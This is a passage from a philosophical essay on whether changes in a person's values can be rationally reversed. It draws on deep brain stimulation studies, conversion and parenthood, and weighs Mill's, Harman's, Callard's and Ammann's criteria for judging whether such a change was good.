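Reasons and causes can also work together. *Religious Conversion, Self-Deception, and Pascal's Wager* (Jones, 1998) describes Pascal as hoping to make his readers want to believe, so that they will put themselves in a situation where belief will form, by taking holy water and having masses said. Faulkner compares this with going to sleep. A person can lie down in the dark for good reasons, but he then has to let sleep come. William James objected that a faith adopted by calculation would lack the inner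 soul of faith. Faulkner answers that the calculating person does not have faith yet, and acquires it only if the practice works.

Faulkner thinks that a change of outlook is never itself a piece of reasoning. He holds that in the fullest kind of conversion, nobody can choose the change, and each outlook is unintelligible from within the other. His model is Saul on the road to Damascus, and he likens the light and the voice to a blow to the head. Williams sees no fixed boundary between rational thought and conversion. Buchak argues in *Faith and Traditions* that moving from one tradition to another can look different in kind from an ordinary change of belief and still result from people acting rationally. The dispute matters less for Simon, because he can choose to swallow a tablet, and Faulkner allows that people can have practical reasons for acts that they know will change their outlook.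 Simon could take the tablet to keep his promise and only afterwards love Helen for herself.

Simon still needs some reason to start. Schwenkler had hoped to show that nobody could be so mistaken as to have no rational way out, but he concluded, to his disappointment, that somebody could. He thinks only an unrelated reason, such as a loved one's invitation or the fresh air of a garden, can make the step rational for such a person. Because of the pill, Simon no longer has loved ones, though he may still like gardens. Faulkner suggests blame as another possibility. Williams thought blame could work by treating someone as if he already had the reason he lacks. If Simon still wants Helen's respect, her anger might persuade him.

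A changed person could also have a reason to go back if their present life goes badly. Faulkner retells Jonathan Lear's account of the Crow, for whom courage meant planting a stick in battle and refusing to retreat from it. On the reservation this was no longer possible. Their chief, Plenty Coups, drew on a dream about a chickadee, a bird that learns from others, and came to see courage in listening and learning how to keep the Crow's land. He could not have reached this view by reasoning from the warrior's standard, but the collapse of that standard gave him reason to look for another. If Simon's quiet life fell apart, he would have a similar reason to try the tablet, even if he could not yet see what was good about love.

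### How far from going back

At any moment Simon either has sufficient reason to take the tablet or does not, so in that sense rational irreversibility is all-or-nothing, although there will be borderline cases because Williams deliberately leaves the limits of rational deliberation vague. But how far Simon is from having sufficient reason is a matter of degree. A promise or a dull winter might be enough to send him back if he prefers his present life by 10 points, but hardly anything would if he prefers it by 60.

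How close a changed person is to having a reason to go back also depends on how much the change altered. Simon's pill removed love but might have left his honesty, his ambition and some respect for the man he used to be, any of which could give him a reason to go back. Someone converted into a pod person keeps far less that could supply such a reason. Simon could also move closer to having a reason, or further from it, as the years pass, without taking another pill.

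## Evidence from people whose values changed

Nobody has had Ruth's implant, but deep brain stimulation is a little like it. A stimulator implanted under the skin of the chest sends a current through electrodes deep in the brain. Doctors use it mostly for movement disorders such as Parkinson's disease, and sometimes for severe obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). The current can alter mood, judgement and habits as well as movement, and doctors can switch it off.

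The off switch works less perfectly than Ruth's. Meier and D'Sa (2025) explain in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making* that the effects of the current can take a few hours to fade. The scars around the electrodes probably never heal, and the brain may undergo other small lasting changes. Patients also usually remember what happened while the current was on. But most of the psychological effects depend on the current, so a patient can go without them for an afternoon and then say whether she wants them back.

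### A man who chose mania

Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues (2004), in *Manipulation of mental competence*, describe a 62-year-old man with advanced Parkinson's disease. Three years after his operation, deep brain stimulation made him manic. He behaved chaotically, had grandiose ideas and ran up serious debts, and a mood stabiliser did not help. When his doctors adjusted the current, his insight and judgement came back, but his Parkinson's symptoms became so severe that he could not leave his bed. No setting controlled his symptoms without making him manic, so he could live either in a nursing home with a clear mind or on a psychiatric ward, manic but able to move and look after himself reasonably well.

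When he was not being stimulated, his doctors considered him competent to decide about his treatment. In that condition he chose the stimulation and the mania that came with it, and he went to a chronic ward of the regional psychiatric hospital under a legal order that followed his wishes.

The man made his choice while unstimulated, and by his standards at that time the manic life was the better of the two on offer. The case therefore doesn't prove that people changed by a device will not go back. Agar worries about changes that are mistakes by the person's earlier standards, and this one was not. The choice also doesn't show that the man saw anything good in mania. Suppose he valued being able to move at 60 and having a clear mind at 40 (the figures are invented). He would then choose stimulation while counting the mania as a loss of 40, and he would welcome any treatment that spared him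 the mania without putting him back in bed. In that respect he is less like Ruth than like the addict who stays addicted because the drawbacks of quitting are too great.

The man's wishes while manic would be better evidence about rational irreversibility, but his doctors considered him incompetent in that state. If he had refused to have the current turned down, he might have been reasoning well from new standards, or the mania might have kept him from reasoning well.

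The philosopher Felicitas Kraemer has suggested another explanation, that he may have felt authentic under stimulation and found his unstimulated life alienating. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* calls this speculative, because it rests on Kraemer's interpretation and not on anything the patient is known to have said. His dread of spending the rest of his life in bed is enough to explain his choice. *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie* (Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert, 2017), a Dutch article on the ethics of using stimulation for psychiatric disorders, also presents the choice simply as one between being bedridden with a sound mind and moving reasonably well while disinhibited.

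### Mood, taste or standard

Many reported effects of deep brain stimulation fall short of a change in standards. *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes a man of 60 who suddenly developed a marked preference for the singer's music after receiving electrodes in the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward circuit. He could have acquired this taste while still valuing music for the same reasons as before.

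Mood can also change a decision without changing the standards behind it. Meier and D'Sa imagine a woman with Parkinson's disease and bowel cancer who must choose between a simple operation that would make her more comfortable and a harder one that might remove the cancer. With her brain stimulator on, her mood is low and she rejects the harder operation as too risky. With the stimulator off, she feels able to face that operation. She understands the options equally well both times and may care just as much about living longer, but her low mood makes the risks and the recovery seem less bearable.

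Other effects are harder to classify as changes in standards. *Clarifying the Normative Significance of ‘Personality Changes’ Following Deep Brain Stimulation* (Pugh, 2020) mentions patients who became hypersexual and others who became apathetic. An apathetic woman might stop seeing her friends because she lacks the energy, or because she now thinks the years she gave them were wasted. Only the second reason would involve a change in her standards, and an observer who knew only that she had stopped seeing her friends could not tell which reason she had.

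de Haan, Rietveld and colleagues (2017), in *Becoming more oneself?*, discuss a theory that tries to draw this line. According to Witt and colleagues, a person's identity changes only when her core attitudes do, and an attitude belongs to the core if many others change along with it. A loss of religious faith would usually qualify, and a new favourite singer would not. As de Haan and colleagues point out, the theory doesn't say how many other attitudes have to change. It is still a better guide to changed standards than a list of unusual behaviour, because someone's standards affect her judgements about many things at once.

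### How common the changes are

Researchers disagree about how often deep brain stimulation changes people. The most reassuring figures come from Merner, Frazier and colleagues (2024), in *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation*. They recruited 52 Parkinson's patients at the Cleveland Clinic before surgery, each with a care partner, usually a spouse. Each patient named the three personal characteristics they most feared losing. Many chose traits such as humour, optimism or sociability. Patients and partners separately rated how strongly the patient showed each characteristic before the operation and 6 and 12 months after it.

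Among the 49 pairs who completed the study, 23 patients reported a meaningful increase in at least one of the characteristics they had feared losing, and 4 reported a meaningful decrease. Their partners reported such increases in 21 patients and decreases in 4. Merner and colleagues counted a change as meaningful if the rating had moved by at least one standard deviation after six months. They had no comparison group of patients without stimulators, so the changes may have come from the stimulation, altered medication or relief at a successful operation.

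Unusually, the patients chose the characteristics before surgery, so the later ratings concern things that mattered by their earlier standards. But the ratings measure how much of a characteristic a patient has, not how much she cares about having it. A man who had feared losing his generosity could truthfully rate himself as generous a year later but no longer think generosity important. The study gives good evidence that most of these patients did not lose what they had valued, but much weaker evidence that they still valued it.

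Scharfenort, Hernström and colleagues (2025), in *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy*, found more change, most of it unwelcome. They asked 17 patients with stimulators whether each of 44 characteristics had increased, decreased or stayed the same since the treatment began, at least four years earlier for half of them. A close relative of each patient answered the same questions. Twelve patients reported becoming less extraverted, and 11 reported higher neuroticism, a tendency towards anxiety and unstable emotions. Fourteen relatives reported higher neuroticism in the patient.

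Much of the gap between the two studies may come from how change was defined in each. Scharfenort and colleagues scored an increase as +1 and a decrease as −1, and treated a trait as changed if its total was not zero. Extraversion had eight items, so a patient who reported a decrease on one and no change on the other seven counted as less extraverted. Merner and colleagues would probably have ignored such a small shift. Their patients also gave a rating before surgery, whereas those in the later study had to remember what they used to be like.

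The stimulator may not have caused all the changes that Scharfenort and colleagues found. They also questioned 15 patients who had no electrodes in the brain and received a Parkinson's drug through a pump into the intestine. Eight reported higher neuroticism, and ten reported being less conscientious. The disease or aging could explain such changes in both groups. Doctors also usually reduce dopamine medication after implanting a stimulator, and Scharfenort and colleagues think this may partly explain the drop in extraversion.

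Selection may also have affected the results. In the first round of recruitment, the researchers invited 67 patients and received 39 questionnaires, 24 of which they could use for this analysis. People who had changed a great deal may have been especially likely or unlikely to reply.

Patients and relatives disagreed significantly about one trait, agreeableness. Eight patients thought they had become more agreeable, while several relatives thought the patient had become less so (the article gives their number as seven in one place and four in another). According to *Personality Changes after Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease*, poor functioning in the circuits between the frontal lobes and deeper parts of the brain may reduce a patient's awareness of her own deficits, which is a reason to take relatives seriously. If a woman thinks she has become more helpful but her husband has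 watched her refuse every request for a month, she is probably wrong about the facts, and he can point this out. But she may agree with him about every refusal and still think she is being helpful, because she believes a helpful wife lets her husband learn to cope. In that case they disagree about what helpfulness requires, and remembering the refusals more accurately would not settle the disagreement.

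Existing studies don't yet show how common such changes are. Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021), in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, note the lack of randomised trials. *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders* reviews 77 publications from the preceding ten years, of which 65 are opinion pieces or reviews, 10 are interview studies and only 2 present quantitative data. Repeated discussion of a few dramatic cases, including the man who chose mania, can make large changes seem more common than they are.

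### Getting an old self back

Stimulation seems to have returned some patients to the condition they were in before illness changed them. Merner and colleagues found that average ratings after surgery approached the levels patients remembered from the past. *Caregivers' burden and deep brain stimulation for Parkinson disease* summarizes a smaller study in which Thomson interviewed 11 patients and their caregivers before surgery and nine months after. Illness had changed the patients' personalities for the worse, and stimulation helped some of them become more like the people they had been.

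People who recover from an illness that changed how they behave had probably kept their earlier standards throughout. A woman whose illness has made her withdrawn can still list sociability among the things she least wants to lose, which shows that she still values it. Her recovery is therefore weak evidence about whether someone who has stopped valuing company could rationally come to value it again.

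She also did not have the operation to get her old character back. As Brennan points out, people with Parkinson's disease have stimulation to relieve their symptoms and do not expect it to change their personality. If she becomes sociable again, she may be delighted, but she will have changed back much as Simon would if Helen dissolved the tablet in his coffee.

Deep brain stimulation for OCD is a harder case, because the treatment is meant to alter thoughts and feelings. *Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder* argues that a personality change that doctors would call a side effect in a Parkinson's patient may be part of recovery in someone with OCD. A man who has spent most of his waking hours washing his hands may have known all along that the washing was excessive. If so, and if he is glad to stop after treatment, the stimulation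 has let him live by a view he already held rather than given him a new one.

De Haan and colleagues interviewed 18 OCD patients about whether deep brain stimulation had changed them as people. They observe that a patient can dislike a change and still say that it has made her more herself, which gives her a strong reason to accept it. For example, a woman who has always given way to others might become blunt and regret the quarrels this causes, yet feel that she is finally speaking for herself. Asking her whether the change was pleasant would not be enough to predict whether she would use an off switch. The interviews also cannot isolate the effect of stimulation, because the treatment included cognitive behavioural therapy and patients often kept taking medication.

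### Changes that cannot be switched off

Most people whose standards of value change do not have electrodes implanted in their brains. The usual examples are parenthood and religious conversion. Evidence from parents who regret having children and converts who leave their religion is harder to interpret than it seems.

Parents can't undo having had a child, so their remaining parents doesn't show whether they would go back. Regret is more informative, but only if one knows the reason for it. A father who regrets having children because he misses long days in his workshop is judging by a standard he held before they were born. A father who regrets it because he cannot give his daughter a safe home may be judging by a standard he acquired through loving her. Both might give the same answer in a survey. Other parents might say they regret becoming parents but still refuse to wish it undone,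 because they love the child they have.

Survey figures are also difficult to apply to oneself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by the philosopher Sarah Moss about a woman who reads that half of all mothers found childbirth miraculous. If the woman intends to decline an epidural (an injection for pain relief), and only 10 per cent of mothers who declined one found childbirth miraculous, she cannot conclude that her own chance is one half. Figures for parental regret present the same problem. To estimate her own chance of regret from the average, someone has to know whether she belongs to a group with a quite different figure, and she may not know which of her traits matter.

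The number of people who leave a church does not show how many have reversed a change in their values. One convert leaves because she never stopped missing her earlier life. Another leaves because her church treats the poor harshly, contrary to the teaching on charity that she came to accept through conversion, and she may have no wish to return to her earlier life. A third stops believing in God but keeps the church's morals. A fourth, who grew up in the religion, may have no earlier adult standards to return to. Of these four women, only the first has clearly gone back by her earlier standards.

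Psychedelic drugs leave the body on their own, so if a person's new outlook outlasts the drug, there is nothing to switch off, as there is with a stimulator. Researchers have found that the result depends heavily on the user's personality, preparation, expectations and intentions (together called "set") and on the surroundings. Someone who takes a psychedelic hoping to become less materialistic, and who later cares less about money, may have changed partly because of that hope. Researchers would therefore need a comparison group with similar hopes. They would also have to measure values separately from mood, since a person who has just recovered from depression may take up old interests again without having changed her mind about their worth.

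Brennan uses the idea of set to separate therapy from enhancement. Patients who want relief from tremor may be disturbed to find themselves with new dispositions, whereas people seeking enhancement would want their minds to change and would be better prepared to accept it. If he is right, unhappy patients are a poor guide to how often enhanced people would want to go back. Enhanced people's readiness to accept the change might also make it more plausible that they would stay enhanced, as Agar predicts, whether or not their lives had improved.

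### Asking the same person twice

Meier and D'Sa propose a procedure that could serve as a direct test. They want doctors to ask patients with stimulators about important treatment decisions twice, once with the current on and once with it off. If the answers agree, the current has made no difference to the decision. If they disagree, the doctors could show the patient a word-for-word record of the reasons she gave for her first answer. She might then change her mind, as Simon might if he took his earlier self seriously as a judge. To be fair to both conditions, the doctors would also have to return her to the first and show her the reasons she gave in the second.

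Suppose doctors ask a woman with a tremor to decide whether to keep her stimulator on. With the current off, she is competent, says that stimulation makes her indifferent to her children, and does not want it. With the current on, she is still competent, has read her earlier reasons, and wants to keep it, even if her tremor would not return without it. If she also saw no further reason to switch it off, this would be a small but real case of a change that can be reversed physically but not rationally. The man who chose mania does not fit this description because he was incompetent in one condition and would have been bedridden in the other.

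Even such a woman's case would leave room for doubt. Meier and D'Sa warn that patients often cannot separate the effects of the current from their own reasoning, and instead combine the two in a single coherent account. If her answers still differed after she had read both sets of reasons, she would have no neutral condition in which to compare them, because the current is always either on or off. Her doctors could ask which answer fits better with the rest of her life, but they seldom know a patient well enough to judge.

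The change in her would also be far smaller than the changes that concern Agar. A stimulator that steadies her hands brings her closer to ordinary human abilities, while radical enhancement would take her far beyond them. She would still live among people much like herself, remember why she used to love her children and be able to go without stimulation for an afternoon. If she still wanted to keep the stimulation, her case would show that a modest change can be rationally irreversible. But even if she asked her doctors to leave it off, someone who had become far more intelligent than Einstein might still see no reason to go back.

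## Whether later approval shows that a change was good

A woman of forty is glad that she grew up, and a pod person is glad that he was converted. Miriam, who left university at 22 for a religious sect that lets in no outside news, is glad she joined and thinks her earlier life was wasted. All three people are sincere, and all three changes are self-endorsing. Yet most people would say that growing up was good for the woman, that conversion was a disaster for the man who became a pod person, and that Miriam's case is at least worrying. If they are right, something other than later approval must distinguish these changes.

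Agar calls growing up a positive transformative change. As McBain explains Agar's term, a change is negative if it alters for the worse how people evaluate the experiences, beliefs and achievements that make up their lives. This definition leaves open how to judge whether a change is for the worse. For Agar, "worse" has to mean worse by somebody's standards, and he judges conversion by the standards people hold beforehand. By those standards, growing up is positive partly because most children look forward to it. A boy who thinks that a life without toys is not worth living would have to expect growing up to be a negative change.

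### Growing up and being enhanced

Supporters of radical enhancement can answer Agar with the example of growing up. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord think that opposition to enhancement often comes from an irrational bias towards the status quo. They point out that children lose things like their delight in climbing trees when they grow up, but most adults are happy with the exchange. If growing up once was good, growing up again into a posthuman might be good too.

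Agar replies that one good transition doesn't show that another would be good. John Danaher's post *Radical Enhancement and Perpetual Childhood* (2014), on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, quotes Agar's definition of an adult as someone with the physical, cognitive and emotional resources to make "final and decisive plans" about her life. Childhood prepares for that stage, so a child's plans are provisional. In his letter to Danaher, Agar argues that adults who expect radical enhancement are in the same position as the child and should judge their present choices by what their enhanced selves will know. But adults who do not expect enhancement can reject the authority of a posthuman judge who finds their love for a spouse or for Jane Austen's novels worthless.

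Expecting a change matters because a future self will have to live with the person's present choices, whether or not the person wants to become her. Agar says that most children want to grow up, and that a child could avoid her adult self's authority by resolving not to. This can't be quite right, because parents should stop an eight-year-old from marrying even if she has sworn never to grow up. She will grow up anyway and have to live with the marriage. On this account, Agar's distinction is defensible, because a reader of Austen who will never be enhanced has no posthuman self who must live with her choices.

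This defence works only once it is settled whether the change will happen. Suppose a drug would keep the girl at eight for ever, and she wants to take it. If she did, no adult self would ever exist to object, but most parents would still refuse to let her. Agar can't explain their refusal by saying only that adults are better informed than children, since posthumans would be better informed than human adults. He could say instead that authority over one's life requires enough rational capacity to plan it, and that further capacity adds no authority. For example, a professor of logic gets no say in whom her neighbour marries, even if she reasons better than he does. On this view, the girl has too little capacity, while a human adult has enough.

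Danaher objects that Agar's definition favours his own conclusion, because it comes close to defining adulthood as the stage after which no further change of values is desirable. He also doubts that one stage of life generally has authority over another, though he makes an exception for someone who loses the ability to make decisions through illness. His objection would be decisive if the definition were meant to prove that human adulthood is the best stage to stop at, but it is weaker against the claim that adults may decide for themselves. Someone entitled to decide for herself can still decide badly, so even a successful defence of Agar's distinction would not show whether she would be better off as a posthuman.

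Agar also worries that nobody has posthuman parents to guide them through enhancement, whereas children have parents to guide them towards adulthood. Danaher answers that the first people to be enhanced could guide the rest. These guides would know far more about the new life than anyone else, but they would recommend it by their later standards, just as pod people would recommend theirs.

### Judges who have lived both lives

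In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill suggested that one pleasure is more desirable than another if almost everyone who has experienced both prefers it without feeling morally obliged to. He used this test to rank the pleasures of the intellect above those of the body. The test could be extended from pleasures to whole lives, so that a change counts as good if people who have lived both lives prefer the new one.

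Usually only people who have changed have lived both lives, which makes it difficult to rely on their approval. An adult has been a child, for example, but a child has not yet been an adult. Similarly, in *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, only the pod people remember both being human and being a pod person. If remembering both lives is enough to make someone a competent judge, the pod people are the only competent judges of their change, and they all approve of it.

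Mill would not accept pod people as judges. He knew that many people who love learning in their youth later sink into idleness, but he denied that they had compared the two and chosen idleness. He thought they had lost the capacity for the higher pleasure of learning because they lacked the time or opportunity to use it. A competent judge must still be able to enjoy both pleasures, and pod people can no longer love.

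That requirement also disqualifies most adults from judging childhood. An adult can remember hide-and-seek, but it no longer thrills her as it did when she was eight. In a poem that Danaher quotes, Lewis Carroll offers all his wealth to be a child again, though only for one summer's day. He may be a better judge than someone who has forgotten what childhood was like, but he still has to imagine the pleasures he has lost.

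For Miriam's sect, the problem is disagreement. Suppose that of every hundred people who joined, seventy have stayed and prefer life inside, while thirty have left and prefer life outside. All hundred have lived both lives, but neither life has the support of almost all of them. Those who left might say that the others can no longer think for themselves, and those who stayed might answer that the leavers never learned to pray. Each group can use Mill's requirement to disqualify the other. Before counting preferences, someone would have to decide which capacities a judge needs.

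### Being glad afterwards

People often decide what to do by asking whether they will be glad of it later. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, thinks this is usually sensible. In her example, she is deciding whether to go to a film or work on a paper. She knows that if she works, she will be glad tomorrow that she did, and concludes that she should work. By "glad" she means preferring what happened to the alternative, whatever one's mood.

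The same reasoning fails for a girl of fourteen deciding whether to have a baby. She can predict that she will love the child and will not wish she had waited. But she should wait, because having a child now would make it much harder to get a good education, and she would be better prepared for motherhood later. Harman denies that love will distort her later judgement. As a mother, she can recognize that things would have gone better overall if she had waited and still reasonably prefer that her child exists. At fourteen she has no child to love, so she does not yet have the same grounds for that preference.

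Harman uses the case to reject a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. Under this principle, a person should prefer something now if she reasonably expects that she will reasonably prefer it later, when she will be no worse placed to judge. A similar principle may hold for beliefs, because beliefs always aim at the truth and the truth stays the same. But a preference can be reasonable because of whom a person loves or what sort of person she has become, and both of these change.

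A simpler objection seems to be that the girl's reasoning supports waiting just as well, because she would then have a different child in her twenties and be glad of that child instead. Harman accepts this but thinks it misses part of the problem, because someone could reply that both choices must then be reasonable, when having a baby at fourteen isn't. Comparing how strongly the girl would approve of each choice does not help either. Harman imagines a woman, Mary, who can barely cope with four children. A fifth would make the whole family worse off, but Mary would be more intensely glad of having the fifth child than of having been prudent, because love involves stronger feelings than prudence does.

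Harman therefore treats future gladness as evidence that can lose its force. This happens if the gladness would be unreasonable, rest on misleading evidence, or come from attachment to someone, or if the person would be glad only because she could not identify with who she would otherwise have been. This last exception matters most for changes in standards. Harman considers joining the army reserves, which would make her more respectful of authority and lead her to value that respect, although she now likes her tendency to challenge authority. On her view, expecting to approve of her new character is not a good reason to enlist. The exception probably applies to pod people and to Miriam, and perhaps to growing up, so their later approval would not show whether any of these changes was good or bad.

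Unlike the lapsed Catholic described earlier, the young mother can judge by standards she still holds that she should have chosen differently, and yet not wish to undo what she did. So a person can fully recognize a mistake without having sufficient reason to reverse it.

Later approval is even harder to rely on when one person chooses for another. Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, retells a story about an old clown from the Fratellini family whose father broke his legs when he was a child to make him walk comically. The clown blessed his father for it, but his blessing hardly makes the injury acceptable. Howard also discusses John Rawls's example of a psychiatrist who uses shock treatment to change a patient's philosophical beliefs. Rawls thinks the patient's later approval would be irrelevant to whether the treatment was justified. Howard thinks Rawls dismisses this approval too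 quickly, because all values have causes and the patient might come to have good reasons of her own for her new values.

Howard proposes considering the attitudes a person would have in every relevant future, including those in which nobody interfered. This can help when the attitudes agree. If a child would be glad to have had piano lessons and sorry to have missed them, both attitudes favour the lessons. The comparison is less useful when the person would approve of whichever future came about. Someone turned into a pod person would be glad of the conversion, but would have been just as glad to escape it.

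### Wants that fit poor circumstances

A girl leaves school at twelve to work in a factory because her parents need the money. She minds at first, but at forty she says that books are for people with nothing better to do and that she is glad she left. Philosophers call wants like hers adaptive preferences, because they have shrunk to fit poor circumstances. They usually compare people like her to the fox in Aesop's fable, who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour.

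Her case is awkward for both Mill's test and the appeal to later gladness. She has known both school and the factory, and she sincerely prefers the factory. Her preference may even be sensible, since longing for school would have made her days harder. Mill could say that she has lost the capacity to enjoy learning, but he would have to show that this is why she prefers the factory.

Approval can deserve weight even when a person's circumstances seem poor to an outsider. Harman discusses deaf adults who are glad that nobody cured their deafness when they were babies. She thinks it is worse to be deaf than to hear, but she does not regard their preference as sour grapes. She considers it reasonable because they value who they have become, and deafness shaped who that is. Howard rejects Harman's claim that deafness is worse. She notes that many deaf people find things in Deaf culture that have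 no clear counterpart in the hearing world. To call their preference adaptive, an outsider must first show that they are badly off, which is the point in dispute.

One partial test is to make the missing option available. The factory worker's employer could offer her paid leave to study. If she accepted and soon wanted to study more, her contempt for books probably depended on their being out of reach. If she refused, she might really prefer the factory, or she might have adapted so thoroughly that the offer could no longer change her preference. The test would not work on pod people, because conversion replaced their standards, and giving them back every opportunity they had as humans would not revive the wants that went with it.

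### Working towards a new value

Opinions held after a change are very uncertain evidence of whether it was good, so we can look at how the change happened. Suppose a man suspects that there is something in poetry he can't yet appreciate. He reads poems that bore him, asks a friend what she hears in them and tries again. Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, calls this aspiration. The aspirant has to keep up an interest that is not yet natural to him and keep trying to get something right before he knows exactly what that involves.

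Callard starts from a puzzle adapted from the philosopher Galen Strawson. If the man's love of poetry follows from values he already has, he has only worked out what he was committed to all along. If it doesn't follow from them, it seems to have just happened to him. He can't create the new value by endorsing it, because he would have to endorse it on the basis of values he already has. And concluding that he ought to love poetry doesn't by itself make him love it.

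In Callard's solution, the later self sets the standard for the earlier one. The aspirant has a poor but improving idea of the person he is trying to become, and his efforts succeed or fail by that person's values. This doesn't require the future to cause the past, since his present desires can cause his efforts.

Aspiration distinguishes growing up from turning into a pod person. Children often practise being adults by copying their parents, whereas people in the film change while they are asleep. But suppose Miriam joined the sect with a vague sense that a life of devotion was worth having. She spent six years learning to pray, often failed, and relied on older members for help. Callard allows for help from parents, teachers and lovers as long as the person takes part in the work. In these respects Miriam resembles the man learning to love poetry.

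Someone who wants to use aspiration as a mark of a good change could accept this result and say that Miriam's change was good. Or he could argue that, since Callard describes aspiration as a way of learning values, Miriam cannot have learned the value of the sect's way of life if it has none. He would then have to decide what that life is worth before he could say whether she had aspired to it. Callard herself aims to explain how people can be responsible for acquiring new values, and her explanation can succeed even if some of the people who work hardest at changing themselves end up worse off.

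### A process the person can steer

Nora Ammann also looks at how values change, in a series of essays that draws on Callard's work. In *Premise one*, Ammann (2023) argues that growing up is more than the unfolding of values a child already has. A child who hates violence might become a pacifist, or might come to believe that the state must have a monopoly on force to keep violence down. Either adult would have developed the child's hatred of violence, so a child's first inclinations do not determine which adult values count as growth.

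Ammann proposes judging a change in values by the legitimacy of the process that produces it, because the change also alters the standards for judging its result. The process is more legitimate the more the person directs it herself and the more easily she can slow, stop or redirect it. In one of Ammann's examples, a man who suspects he is missing something goes to concerts until he loves jazz. In another, a woman comes to love jazz because a cult uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. They end up with the same taste, but only the man could have changed course freely at any point.

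Conversion into a pod person clearly fails this test. Miriam's change fails too if the sect read her letters, kept her short of sleep and threatened to cut her off from all her friends if she left. She may have worked hard at her new values, but the sect made it very difficult for her to stop.

Growing up is not a perfect fit, since no child can stop it and adults choose much of what shapes her. Howard points out that parents constantly influence their children's values without consent, and that hardly anyone objects when they do it through education. A defender of legitimacy could require only that a child gain more control as she becomes able to use it, a weaker condition that ordinary upbringing usually meets. Miriam was already an adult when she joined, and her control shrank with every year she stayed.

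Ammann does not claim that legitimate changes are always good or that illegitimate ones are always bad. For example, a man could freely and gradually teach himself to enjoy cruelty. She also accepts that her test would normally rule out pressing a button that made everyone peaceful, even though many people would welcome the result.

### Where the marks conflict

In the table, "for" means that a mark supports a change, and "against" means that it counts against the change. Mill's test has two rows because its result depends on which judges count, and later gladness has two because its result depends on which kinds of gladness count.

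| Mark | Growing up | Pod aliens | Miriam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges who have lived both lives | For | For | Divided |
| Judges who can still enjoy both | Few, if any | None | Disputed |
| Later gladness alone | For | For | For |
| Later gladness with Harman's exceptions | Probably no evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
| Aspiration | Mostly for | Against | For |
| Legitimate process | Mostly for | Against | Against |

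None of the marks counts against growing up. Marks based only on later opinion count in favour of the pod aliens case, while those based on the history of the change count against it. The two historical marks give different results for Miriam, because she worked towards her new values but did so in a place that made it hard to turn back. Only legitimacy matches common opinion about all three cases. This match supports legitimacy less than it seems to, because Ammann argues for legitimacy partly from people's intuitions about very similar examples, including a cult.

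No test of whether a change was good is neutral between all possible standards. Anyone can find out whether a person is glad she changed, but treating her gladness as decisive favours her later standards. Mill's test depends on which capacities a judge needs. The test of aspiration either takes its standard from the later self or requires a separate judgement that the new value is worth having. The test of legitimacy relies on the assumption that people should direct their own lives, but Miriam's sect might teach that self-will causes most unhappiness and that giving it up is the purpose of joining.

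A mark can still be neutral between two particular sets of standards if both include it. Before Miriam joined the sect, she thought it wrong to lie about important matters, and the sect teaches the same. If she discovers that the recruiters lied to her about what happens to members who leave, she can condemn the lie by both her earlier and later standards. She may then resemble Harman's young mother, who knows that she should have chosen differently but does not wish her choice undone. A pod person has much less in common with the human he replaced, and he may see nothing wrong with secretly leaving a pod in a family's cellar.

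## Whose standards should decide before the change

On the evening before her operation, Ruth can still refuse the implant. She will be able to switch it off afterwards, but if the argument about reversal is right, she will have no reason to. Someone who moves to a new town and is miserable there learns from her misery that she should leave. Ruth will get no such warning, because she will judge the enhanced life by her later standards and approve of it, even if it was a mistake by her earlier ones. If she wants to protect what she cares about now, she has to do it before the operation.

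She knows the four scores from the earlier example. The old life is worth 70 and the enhanced one 40 by her present standards, but 20 and 90 by the standards she would acquire. Paul, as quoted by Blackford, asks which preferences should concern a person most in this position: "Your preferences now, or your preferences after the experience?"

### Present values first

In his paper on the pod aliens, Agar argues that people facing a transformative change may appropriately give their existing attitudes to possible experiences and achievements priority over the attitudes they expect to have later. On this view, they shouldn't welcome conversion, however pleasant they know it will be, and Ruth should compare 40 with 70 and cancel the operation.

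One reason to agree with Agar is that a skilled enough surgeon could make almost any life attractive to a person by changing her standards to suit it. Suppose he offers Ruth a life of sorting gravel, together with an operation that would make her score that life at 95. If only her later standards counted, she would have more reason to accept this offer than the enhancement. Most people would refuse, because they want later satisfaction only from a life in which they can already see some point.

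Predicted attitudes can also fail to settle a choice. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, imagines a writer, Cheragh, who has a novel in mind that would meet her present literary standards. Writing it would raise those standards, and she would then wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't write it, her standards will stay the same and she will wish she had. Cheragh will regret either choice, unlike Ruth, who will approve of either. By Cheragh's present standards, she should write the novel.

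Someone who puts present values first can still care for a future self whose tastes will differ. Pettigrew describes a man, Erik, whose pension scheme offers him a trip to a white-knuckle theme park when he is ninety, in return for an extra £50 now. Erik would love the trip today but probably won't at ninety. Putting his present values first doesn't commit him to paying. His love of rollercoasters is a taste, and if he rides them because he thinks enjoyment worth having, his present standards already give him reason to save for something he will enjoy at ninety.

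The view is harder to defend when a person's present standards are bad. Suppose a man who despises people of another faith is offered work in a town where many of them live, and foresees that he would lose his prejudice there. By his present values, he should stay at home. Agar could say that the man has a moral reason to change, whether or not the change would be good for him. But since Agar denies that any objective standpoint exists for comparing lives, he can't add that the man would be better off without the prejudice, unless something else the man already values supports this.

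### Present values that welcome change

Blackford also thinks people should choose by their present values, mainly because he sees no plausible alternative. He doubts that the idea of values with authority over people regardless of what they want is coherent. He thinks choosing by present values would keep people the same if they wanted to keep those values unchanged, but that most people do not. They take first jobs, join the army and have children, knowing that each may change what matters to them.

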